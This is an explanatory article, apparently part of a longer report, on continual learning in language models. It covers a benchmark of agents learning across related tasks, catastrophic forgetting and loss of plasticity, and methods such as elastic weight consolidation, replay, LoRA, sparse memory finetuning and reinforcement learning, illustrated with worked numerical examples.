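If the right hypothesis is not among those a learner can consider, its prior P(*h*) is effectively zero, and no amount of data will raise it. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that for open-ended learning the right hypothesis is far outside a language model's range, however large its context. His example of open-ended learning is how humanity, between 30,000 BC and today, invented new fields and then further fields that build on them. He doubts that language models can do this at all. If they can, he expects them to need repeated weight updates, because he thinks they struggle with large bodies of interrelated ideas that are unlike anything in their training data.

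Subramani and colleagues agree about the interrelated ideas. Their example is Talkie, a model trained without modern data. They expect that training it on modern texts would yield useful scientific insights more easily than putting modern breakthroughs into a 10-million-token context. They present this as an aid to intuition, not as an experiment.

These arguments apply more to discovery than to ordinary jobs. Developers train models on a lot of text about accounting, so an assistant at the clerk's firm mainly needs local facts and habits. The weak point in Byrnes's argument is the assumption that a frozen model can't form a new idea from old ones by reasoning in writing and then build on it. People do something similar with pencil and paper, although their brains also change as they do it.

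### Continual Learning Bench

In a talk about the benchmark, Asawa complained that people discuss how smart agents are but not how much they learn. Most tests consist of unrelated problems, so a stronger model scores higher whether or not it learns anything during the test. Asawa and colleagues wrote sequences of related tasks with a hidden structure that no model could know from training. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that what a model learned from earlier tasks could help with later ones.

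| Domain | Tasks in sequence | What the agent can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including ones that fall silent |
| Software repair | 19 bugs in two projects | Where the code lives and how to test it |
| Disease forecasting | 20 analyses of five studies | Factors that predict survival across studies |
| Database queries | 40 questions | The meaning of obscure tables and columns |
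| Poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed habits |
| Furniture sales | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates by product and city |

In the database task, for example, electronics prices are in cents and other prices are in dollars. An agent earns more by answering correctly with fewer exploratory queries. After question 20 the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

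To separate learning from prior ability, the researchers ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every task. The normalised gain is

gain = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*₀)

where *r*₁ is the average reward with experience, *r*₀ the average without it, and *r*ₘₐₓ the maximum possible. On the database questions, GPT-5.4 averaged about 0.14 when starting afresh and 0.35 with the earlier session in its context. It therefore captured about 24% of the improvement open to it.

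The researchers tested 12 systems. "Full context" means the software kept the whole history in the context window until it was full. The reward column compares each system with a GPT-5.4 that starts afresh, so a negative score means the system did worse than that baseline.

| System | Model | Gain (%) | Reward (%) | Cost per run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 22.3 | 30.4 |
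| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 19.0 | 38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 15.1 | 18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | 10.2 | 49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 3.5 | 31.5 |
| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | 27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 | −0.2 | 13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 62.8 |
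| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 14.3 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | −5.6 | 15.2 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. The top results in their table support this, and ACE did poorly despite being the most expensive system tested. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 and the full context had almost the same gain, with wide margins of error. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad had a higher gain than the full context.

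On the database questions, GPT-5.4 gained more with Mem0 than with the full context. On the radio scans, where the agent had to build one map from many partial observations, its gain with the full context was nearly twice its gain with Mem0. This suggests that retrieval works well for separate facts and less well for lessons that have to be drawn from many cases, though two tasks are weak evidence for that.

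Notes could also make performance worse. In the poker games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 2.6 big blinds (the larger of the game's two compulsory bets) per hand when it started afresh, but only about 1.0 with its notepad. In the disease task, an agent with notes from earlier studies found that the data for its fifteenth study lacked the variables defining 28 of the 36 patient groups. It treated those groups as not applicable and gave all 28 the same estimate, although it had seen relevant evidence in earlier studies. In the sales task, an agent raised its growth forecast for a king-size bed from zero to about 16% a year because of a single round of feedback.

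The maximum gain is unreachable in some tasks, so the top gain of 25% is better than it sounds. A perfect database score would require answering every question, including the first, without a single query. According to the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, human performance is still being measured, so nobody yet knows how far these systems are from a capable person. The sequences are also short compared with a job, and none of the 12 systems updated its weights.

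### Which changes called for new weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small model with about 8 billion weights. Four methods change the model's weights, including self-distillation, which keeps the model close to its own earlier answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Two others, ACE and GEPA, work in text. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. The remaining two compress context, one of them using cartridges.

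The researchers varied how the world changed between rounds of learning:

| Change | Methods outside the weights | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| New subjects: tool use, then finance, then biology | GEPA improved by almost 40% in finance, then lost nearly all of it after biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting level in all three |
| Facts revised on Wikipedia | GEPA scored highest on new facts (0.24 of 1 in the last round), but fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on unchanged ones | GRPO gained 1.6 points on average without harming unchanged facts |
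| Stock movements after company filings, 2015–2020 | GEPA and ACE got worse on future years; cartridges stayed at 55–58% | Self-distillation reached about 62% on future years; GRPO got worse |
| Chains of three dependent steps in a mail program | An ACE playbook raised success from 32.4% to 46.5% | Fine-tuning raised success from 0 to 40.0% |

On this evidence, outside memory was enough to make an agent better at using a familiar program, while weight updates worked better for learning one subject after another. The mail results come from different models, though. The playbook was used by a model with 32 billion weights, while the fine-tuned 8-billion model learned from a stronger model's successful attempts, so its improvement didn't come from its own experience. Success with either method fell towards zero when the chains grew to ten steps.

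The results on facts are less reliable. Many of the Wikipedia revisions only changed the format, and when the researchers filtered these out, the damage to unchanged facts disappeared. Most methods then learned nothing measurable, though on the last batch GRPO scored about 0.22, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. None of the eight methods could look anything up. An assistant that can open the current Wikipedia page doesn't need to have memorised it, so the test doesn't show that a model needs new weights to keep up with changed facts.

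The stock-market task doesn't settle much either. By the end of the sequence, only one future year remained, with 50 test filings, so an accuracy of 62% means about 31 correct answers, compared with 25 expected from guessing. Cartridges, which don't change the model's weights, were the steadiest method. Compression seems to have helped here, regardless of where the compressed lesson was stored.

The researchers also gave the mail tasks to larger models without any training. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with a window of a million tokens, completed 47% of single-step tasks and 7% of five-step chains. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a window about an eighth as long, completed 70% and 23%. The researchers infer that the difficulty lies in using a long record, not in storing it. Since Gemini was also weaker on single steps, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the window.

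### The models of autumn 2026

All of these results come from models that newer ones have since surpassed. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Continual Learning Bench still listed only the original 12 systems, although Snorkel's leaderboards for other tests included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

The nearest substitute is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a system has to learn skills as it goes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. This is the developer's own figure, but it suggests that a model can learn an unfamiliar task within a session.

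However, each ARC environment is stable and self-contained. An employee has to carry lessons from one assignment to the next and notice when they are no longer true, which the agents in the database task struggled to do.

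## Why do neural networks forget what they knew?

Notes and long context windows give a model more information without changing its existing abilities. Updating its weights is riskier because it can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills. Very long training can also cause loss of plasticity, a separate failure in which the network gets worse at learning new things. A system that learned from its users for years would have to avoid both problems.

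### A network with two weights

A neural network uses the same weights for everything, so changing them to improve one task can alter its answers on all the others. Sharing weights also lets the network apply what it learned from one customer to another. A lookup table stores each fact in its own row, so adding a new row can't damage an old one, but the table can't answer a case it doesn't contain.

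Two weights are enough to show the problem. Take a network that multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Task A maps the input (1, 1) to 2, and the weights (1, 1) solve it. Task B maps the input (1, 0) to 0, but with these weights the network answers 1. Now train it on task B only, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size η of 0.5. Because *x*₂ is 0 in task B, the gradient for *w*₂ is zero, and only *w*₁ moves:

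| Steps on task B | Weights | Answer on B (target 0) | Answer on A (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0.25, 1) | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Many | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The network has learned B and forgotten A, although the weights (0, 2) would have solved both tasks. Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 solves A, and any pair with *w*₁ = 0 solves B. Training on B moved the weights to the nearest solution of B instead, because the loss for B doesn't measure error on A.

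Each step on B changes the answer on A by

−η × (error on B) × (**x**_A · **x**_B)

The last factor is the overlap between the two inputs, here 1×1 + 1×0 = 1. If it were zero, learning B would not affect A. In a deep network, the effect depends mostly on the overlap between the internal states that the inputs produce, which is much harder to predict.

Going back to A helps. Training on A from (0, 1) leads to (0.5, 1.5), and another round on B leads to (0, 1.5), where the answer on A is 1.5, up from 1. Each further pair of rounds halves the remaining error, so a network that keeps alternating between the tasks approaches (0, 2).

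Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two, and it forgot how to add one. Robert French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) recounts that they also imitated a classic experiment on human memory, and again the network forgot catastrophically rather than gradually. Roger Ratcliff soon reported similar results for networks of various types and sizes.

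### How much do language models forget?

An average test score can hide forgetting. If a model loses ten facts and gains ten others, its score stays the same. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore counted the questions that a model answered correctly before further training and incorrectly afterwards, and subtracted an estimate for lucky guesses. They applied this to instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table below shows the results for the Qwen2.5 family, with the number of questions forgotten divided by the number known in the last column.

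| Model size (weights) | Known before (%) | Forgotten (%) | Share of known questions lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 50.2 | 8.5 | 17 |
| 7 billion | 58.6 | 8.2 | 14 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 8.0 | 11 |
| 32 billion | 72.3 | 6.7 | 9 |

These losses were milder than much of the earlier literature reported, and the same training made the models better at mathematics. But the losses were uneven. On a group of general-knowledge questions, the model with 3 billion weights forgot 6.8% and the one with 14 billion forgot 23.4%.

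Forgetting can also affect behaviour that knowledge tests don't cover. For *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on legal and medical material and measured many kinds of ability before and after. A Qwen 3 model with 80 billion weights, trained on legal data, gained 0.4% on a broad knowledge test and 0.7% on a test of following instructions, but lost 16.4% on a measure of how well its abilities hold up across languages. A developer who ran only the first two tests would have missed this loss.

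### Does scale solve it?

Thede and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's size and how much it forgot, but other studies found that larger models forgot less. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, and larger ones kept more. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports much less forgetting in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights than in one with half a billion. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in robot control, based on two models trained from scratch with the same vision component. The model whose language and action component had 17 million weights forgot some of its earlier tasks, while the one with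 250 million got slightly better at them.

One explanation is that larger networks represent different things with less overlap. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises earlier work suggesting that the internal states of pretrained models become closer to perpendicular as the models grow. In the two-weight network, perpendicular inputs would have had zero overlap, so learning B would not have harmed A.

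However, models of different sizes often differ in other ways too, such as how much fine-tuning text they get per weight. In *Pythia*, a family of open models used to study scale, forgetting fell from 3.1 nats in the model with 160 million weights to 0.10 in the one with 12 billion, according to *A Deafening Silence* (2026). (A nat is a unit of loss. A rise of 3.1 nats means the probability a model gives the correct next token falls to about 1/22 of what it was, while a rise of 0.1 cuts it by about a tenth.) But each model had the same amount of fine-tuning text, so the largest had far less text per weight. The large models also forgot when the researchers gave them more text. In the translation study, forgetting likewise became severe as the fine-tuning set grew from about 100,000 sentences to 54 million.

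Forgetting also depends on how much of the model's capacity is already in use. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained two versions of a tiny model mostly on English, then trained them on more Spanish with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. The version first trained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without losing English. The version first trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Among models that performed equally well after pretraining, larger ones forgot less because they had more spare capacity.

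Making a model larger may not reduce forgetting if the new task is demanding. In *RL's Razor* (2025), larger models started out more capable, but ordinary fine-tuning to high accuracy on science questions substantially damaged older abilities at every size tested.

A larger model probably forgets less than a smaller one from the same modest amount of fine-tuning. That is reassuring for a developer who fine-tunes a model once, but a system that learns continually would keep training on new material for as long as people used it.

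### Erased or only hidden?

A model that fails to answer a question may still have the knowledge it needs. Harmon and colleagues found that models specialised for programming sometimes answered general questions with computer code, so the scoring software missed the answer. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt considerably reduced the apparent forgetting. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call such cases "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They argue that a drop in performance often reflects a loss of "task alignment", the model's readiness to use its knowledge in the way a task requires, and that the first few training steps on a new task can disrupt it.

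In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of biographies of fictional people until it recalled every fact, then continued training on new people only. The new answers overlapped with those in one of the old sets. Recall of the other old set collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although none of the old biographies had reappeared in training, and later declined again, slowly and permanently.

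To explain the recovery, Palit and colleagues built a simplified memory in which each fact has a key that is partly shared with all the others:

*k*ᵢ = √α μ + √(1−α) *e*ᵢ

Here μ is the part all keys share, *e*ᵢ is the part unique to one fact, and α is about equal to the overlap between any two keys. At the start of fine-tuning, the errors on the new facts all push in the same direction, towards the group of answers that those facts use. Because the keys overlap, each update moves the internal states for *all* facts in that direction, at a speed proportional to α. The model then favours answers from the new group even for old facts whose answers lie outside it. But the states for the old facts have moved together, so the differences between them survive, and for most of these facts the right answer still ranks first within its own group.

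The recovery depends on normalisation, an operation that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. The large common shift takes up most of that length, leaving little for the part of the state that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, it needs more of the length for that part, so further training shrinks the shift and the model can recall the old facts again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the lasting decline. Palit and colleagues tested this explanation on a transformer and found that subtracting the common shift removed the collapse. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts.

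A test soon after an update can greatly overstate how much a model has lost, but long training on new material does destroy some of its knowledge. The experiments tested facts with short answers, and broader abilities may behave differently. The difference between apparent and actual loss also matters for safety training, which later fine-tuning can weaken.

### Losing the ability to learn

Catastrophic forgetting makes a network worse at old tasks, but a network can also lose its ability to learn new ones. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a long series of simple image tasks. In each task, a network trained on 1,200 images to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks stayed equally difficult on average, so a network that kept its ability to learn should have done as well on the last as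 on the first. Well-tuned networks reached up to 88% correct on early tasks. By the 2,000th, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

Forgetting can't explain this, because the tests covered only the current task. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of image, five more at a time, while continuing to train on all the earlier ones. At first it did better than a network that started afresh at each stage, which suggests its earlier training helped. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

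A simulated ant-like robot trained with reinforcement learning failed more dramatically. It learned to walk with PPO, a standard algorithm that developers also use on language models. Its performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed, even though nothing in its surroundings had changed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every attempt.

Inactive units are part of the cause. Many networks use units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If training shifts a unit's incoming weights so far that its input is negative for every example, it always outputs zero. Slight changes to those weights then don't affect the loss, so their gradient is zero and gradient descent can't reactivate the unit. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 versions of a handwriting task, each with the pixels rearranged differently, and up to 25% of the units became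 inactive. With Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, the figure was about 60%.

The weights also grew larger, and the remaining units became more alike, so fewer of them contributed anything distinct. These changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity, because dropout, a common technique that randomly switches units off during training, made it worse without noticeably worsening any of the three measures.

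Work since then has added other possible causes. *SingularClip* (2026) describes how gradients left over from earlier tasks can point the wrong way for the current one. It also explains why large weights slow learning. If multiplying all the weights by *c* leaves the output unchanged, as it can in networks with normalisation layers, it also divides the gradient by *c*. Doubling the weights therefore halves the gradient, and learning can eventually stall.

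In *Forager*, Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked whether some agents fail because they can't remember enough of their surroundings. They used a simple grid world, also called Forager, in which an agent collects mushrooms and sees only the squares around it. In one test, the values of the mushrooms changed every 250,000 steps without warning. An agent using PPO, a standard learning algorithm, got steadily worse with each change, while one using DQN, another standard algorithm, declined only slightly. Methods for preserving plasticity stopped the PPO agent's decline, but it still did much worse than a search program that could see the whole world and knew the rewards.

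It helped much more when Tang and colleagues gave the PPO agent memory, in the form of a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. The agent stopped losing plasticity and came close to the search program. Its score fell when they froze its weights, which shows that it was still learning. They attribute the improvement to the agent using its memory to work out where it is and anticipate the changes, which leaves it less to relearn each time. This suggests that a good context window or store of notes could reduce the strain on a language model's weight updates as well as substitute for them.

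Memory was not enough in the hardest version, where a species died out after the agent had eaten 10,000 of its mushrooms and a new species replaced it. Every agent stopped improving early in the 10 million steps, and none matched even a search program with the same limited view.

It isn't clear how far any of this applies to large language models. Dohare and colleagues used much smaller networks because a systematic study of language models would have cost too much, and they note that plasticity loss may not appear over a small number of tasks. In the handwriting experiment, it was also mildest in the largest networks. Tang and colleagues say that training on many parallel streams of experience reduces the problem. If that holds for language models, a central model learning from many copies might keep its plasticity longer than one copy learning alone.

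### Stability and plasticity

A learner needs enough plasticity to learn new things and enough stability to retain what it already knows. The easiest way to gain one is to give up some of the other. A network that takes no gradient steps never forgets anything, while one that takes large steps learns quickly but can lose much of what it knew. Marek and colleagues found that smaller steps reduced forgetting, but only up to a point, and that training took proportionally longer.

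However, they deny that the two aims must conflict. They think a network can learn without forgetting if it has spare capacity and its training includes some signal to preserve old behaviour. The two-weight network supports this view, since (0, 2) solves both tasks and training on both would find it. Thede and colleagues are more pessimistic. In their experiments, restraining changes to the whole model reduced forgetting only by making the fine-tuning less effective, and they regard this trade-off as fundamental. They also measured many more kinds of ability, though the two groups tested different remedies.

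Tasks conflict unavoidably when a network lacks the capacity to fit them all. Suppose the two-weight network must also learn task C, which maps (0, 1) to 1. Tasks A and B already require the weights (0, 2), which give 2 instead of 1 on task C, so no pair of weights solves all three.

Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. A model with 100 billion weights could then hold 25 to 50 gigabytes. At the rate assumed earlier, a million working copies would produce 12 billion tokens an hour, or about 48 gigabytes of plain text at four characters a token. Most of that text would be repetitive, and a model would not need to memorise it word for word. Even so, a central model that learned from all the copies would have to compress their experience heavily, and over the years it might have to lose some old knowledge to make room.

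### How the brain may divide the work

People learn new skills throughout their lives without losing old ones in this way, as *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) observes. In 1995, partly in response to the failures of neural networks, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an influential theory that the brain does this with two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, records individual experiences quickly and keeps them separate, so similar events interfere less. The neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, learns slowly and extracts what many experiences have in common.

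On this theory, the hippocampus replays recent experiences to the neocortex, especially during sleep, and the neocortex learns them gradually, mixed with older material. The theory fits the symptoms of patients with hippocampal damage, who have trouble forming new memories and often lose recent ones but keep much of their older knowledge. The mixing serves the same purpose as alternating between tasks A and B, which led the two-weight network to a solution for both.

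An assistant's stored notes are something like the fast system, but its weights, which correspond to the slow system, are frozen, so the notes don't change them. If its developer trained the weights on the clerk's corrections alone, the assistant would be like a brain whose neocortex learned each day's events at full speed, with no reminders of anything older. Language models may have an advantage here because they can generate text that resembles their original training data. Marek and colleagues found that this text could serve as the reminders.

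## Which methods let a model keep learning, and how well do they work?

The two-weight network forgot task A because the loss for task B didn't measure error on A. Continual learning methods try to compensate for this. Some keep important weights near their old values or mix old examples into the training. Others confine each update to a small part of the network, or choose training material that the model can learn from without changing much. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces several of these approaches in deep networks to studies from 2016 and 2017. Much of the evidence on language models is newer, and some of it conflicts.

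### Penalties on changing important weights

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2016. When a network has learned an old task, EWC estimates how much each weight matters to it. Training on a new task then minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σₖ *F*ₖ (θₖ − θ*ₖ)²

Here θ*ₖ is the value of weight *k* after the old task, *F*ₖ is its importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value. The spring is stiffer for more important weights, so weights that hardly affect the network's answers on the old task can still change freely. To estimate *F*ₖ, the software measures how much a small change in the weight alters the log-probability of those answers, then averages the square of that sensitivity.

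In the two-weight network, both weights are equally important to task A, so *F* is 1 for each. With λ = 1, training on task B minimises

½*w*₁² + ½(*w*₁ − 1)² + ½(*w*₂ − 1)²

Task B pulls the first weight towards 0 and the penalty pulls it equally hard towards 1, so it settles at 0.5. Nothing moves the second weight from 1. The network then outputs 0.5 on task B, where the target is 0, and 1.5 on task A, where the target is 2, so it is off by 0.5 on both.

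Changing the penalty strength λ only shifts error between A and B. The error is 1/(1+λ) on A and λ/(1+λ) on B, so the total is always 1. With λ = 9, for example, the error is 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B, which means the network has learned very little about B.

The weights (0, 2) would solve both tasks, but EWC can't reach them because it penalizes each weight's change separately. Lowering the first weight by 1 and raising the second by 1 doesn't change the answer on A. A penalty that also accounted for pairs of weights would be ½(Δ₁ + Δ₂)², where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the two weights. This penalty would be zero at (0, 2), so training on B would end there.

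Such a penalty needs a number for every pair of weights, so a model with 8 billion weights would need 6.4 × 10¹⁹ numbers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the full form in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, then drop the pairwise terms because there are too many. They consider even the simpler version hard to scale when training runs across many machines, because it requires extra gradient computations and stored statistics for the weights.

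EWC can still help a language model keep its earlier abilities. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang et al., 2026), a survey led by Huawei researchers, mentions experiments in which penalties like EWC's reduced forgetting while Google's Gemma 2 continued its pretraining. The survey adds that the result depends on estimating accurately how important each weight is. *RL's Razor* gives a reason to doubt that weights are the right thing to protect. In a small image experiment, importance-weighted changes in the weights explained 58% of the variation in forgetting, while changes in the network's outputs explained 96%. The size of a change to the weights did not reliably predict whether it would do harm.

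A developer can therefore penalise changes in the model's outputs instead. In distillation, the old version of the model serves as a teacher, and the new version is trained to assign similar probabilities to possible outputs. But if the two are compared only on prompts from the new task, the penalty may miss changes in how the model handles earlier tasks.

### Replay of old data

Replay puts the missing error back into the loss by training on old and new examples together. Starting from (1, 1), with a step size of 0.5 and both tasks in every step, the two-weight network develops like this:

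| Steps on both tasks | Weights | Answer on B (target 0) | Answer on A (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1.25) | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | (0.375, 1.375) | 0.375 | 1.75 |
| Many | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |

After one step, the network has the same weights as when EWC stopped. But with replay, the error on A now produces a gradient that raises the second weight until it makes up for the fall in the first, without anyone having to work out which weights were important.

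Replay is among the most common methods in practice, according to Jiang and colleagues, but it can require more computation as experience accumulates. Suppose an assistant trains every night on that day's work and on everything from earlier days. After a year it will have processed 66,795 days' worth of material to learn from 365 days. If old material instead makes up a fixed tenth of each night's training, the nightly computation stays level, but by the end of the year each past day gets about one three-thousandth as much training per night as the latest one.

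The share of old material matters in theory too. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which an old and a new behaviour compete for probability. If a share λ of the fine-tuning examples shows the old behaviour, the best-fitting model gives that behaviour the same share of the probability. A real model can often tell from a request which behaviour fits, so it shouldn't need old examples to make up half its training. But the result shows why a very small share of them may not be enough.

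Much of the research on replay is about which examples to keep. Some methods keep typical cases, others keep cases near the boundary between two categories, and one adjusts the amount of replay based on how similar the old and new tasks are. Privacy is a harder problem. The clerk's firm may not want the developer to store its invoices for years for replay. A model can instead generate its own training examples. Marek and colleagues found that this could protect old abilities, but the generated text may contain invented facts, which training would reinforce.

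### Updating a small part of the network

Another approach leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common version, the developer adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If *B* and *A* are only 16 numbers wide, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Training and storing them takes few resources, and removing them restores the original model.

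But while the addition is in use, it affects every input. A LoRA adapter trained on invoices also affects how the model answers questions about medicine. The developer can train a separate adapter for each kind of work and have another component choose between them, as in some systems in Jiang and colleagues' survey. This prevents new training from overwriting an old adapter, but each new task requires another adapter, and the component can choose the wrong one, much as a search through stored notes can fail.

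Sparse memory finetuning confines the changes to a smaller part of the model. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) replaced one layer in the middle of a model with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but both are trained weights that stay in the model. Each lookup for a token reads only a few dozen slots, so most of the memory goes unused in any given answer.

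Updating every slot that a new example reads still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore gave each slot *i* a score:

score(*i*) = (share of the current batch's reads that go to *i*) × log[(*N* + 1)/(*n*ᵢ + 1)]

*N* is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and *n*ᵢ is how many of those batches read the slot. Suppose one slot gets 5% of the current reads, but 999 of the ordinary batches also read it, so it scores about 0.00005. Another slot gets only 1% of the current reads, but just 9 ordinary batches read it, so it scores 0.046. The second slot is much more specific to the new fact, so it gets the update and the first stays fixed.

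In the main experiment, a model with 1.3 billion weights learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, training on a batch of paraphrases for each. The researchers then tested it on a different set of questions, Natural Questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with sparse updates to 500 slots at a time. With sparse updates, the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other two methods. The researchers used a different optimiser for sparse updates, but these also caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same one.

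A second test more closely resembled a system that learns as it reads. The model went through 1,824 passages from Wikipedia documents, taking a gradient step on rewritten versions of each before moving to the next. All three methods could reach the same score on questions about the documents, but the sparse method again did much less damage to the model's performance on other tasks.

The results were less favourable when researchers added memory to a model built without it. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) re-implemented the method on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights and trained it on 60,000 four-option medical exam questions. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

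| Method | Medical exam (%) | General trivia (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4 | 25.6 | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory added to the original layers | 36.9 | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Sparse memory replacing original layers | 35.4 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 16.3 | 18.9 |

The added memory preserved old abilities but learned only about half as much as LoRA. In the original experiment, the sparse method forgot less without learning less. Replacing original layers damaged the model before it had learned much. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier report by the same four researchers, also found little forgetting, but the best rule for choosing slots changed from one dataset to another. Sparse memory therefore limits forgetting on a second kind of model too, but the claim that it does so without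 reducing learning has not held up.

### Learning from the model's own outputs

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers supplied by others. Reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts and often does less damage to its existing abilities. *RL's Razor* compared the two methods on a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, which learned to solve mathematics problems, answer science questions or use software tools. The researchers trained dozens of versions and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, scores on old abilities barely changed as the model improved at the new task. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old abilities, especially when the new task was mathematics. The result was similar for a robot-control model with 7 billion weights that learned to pick up a can.

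The proposed explanation is that a model learning from its own attempts takes a shorter path to success. A standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log[*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)]

Suppose the invoicing assistant writes "30 days" 60% of the time, "60 days" 36% of the time and "two months" 4% of the time. Either of the last two is correct for the county hospital. If the assistant trains only on its own correct attempts, it moves towards writing "60 days" 90% of the time and "two months" 10% of the time. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one is 0.92. If it trains instead on a supervisor's examples that always use "two months", it has to move to a phrase it rarely wrote, and the divergence is 3.22. Both versions get the hospital's invoice right, but the second has changed much more.

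*RL's Razor* reports that the further a model's outputs on a new task diverge from the original model's, the more it tends to forget old tasks. A curve fitted to this relationship explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels would require the least change in outputs, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Keeping the change in outputs small therefore seems to reduce forgetting, and reinforcement learning is one way to do that.

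Learning from its own attempts protected the model's old abilities, whether or not the training also used the wrong ones. An algorithm that trained only on the model's correct answers did about as well as GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely. A method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

Later work has weakened the rule. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on models with 7 and 8 billion weights. More divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting on another, which was made of biomedical questions. Neither pattern is well established, because there were only six results for each combination of model and test.

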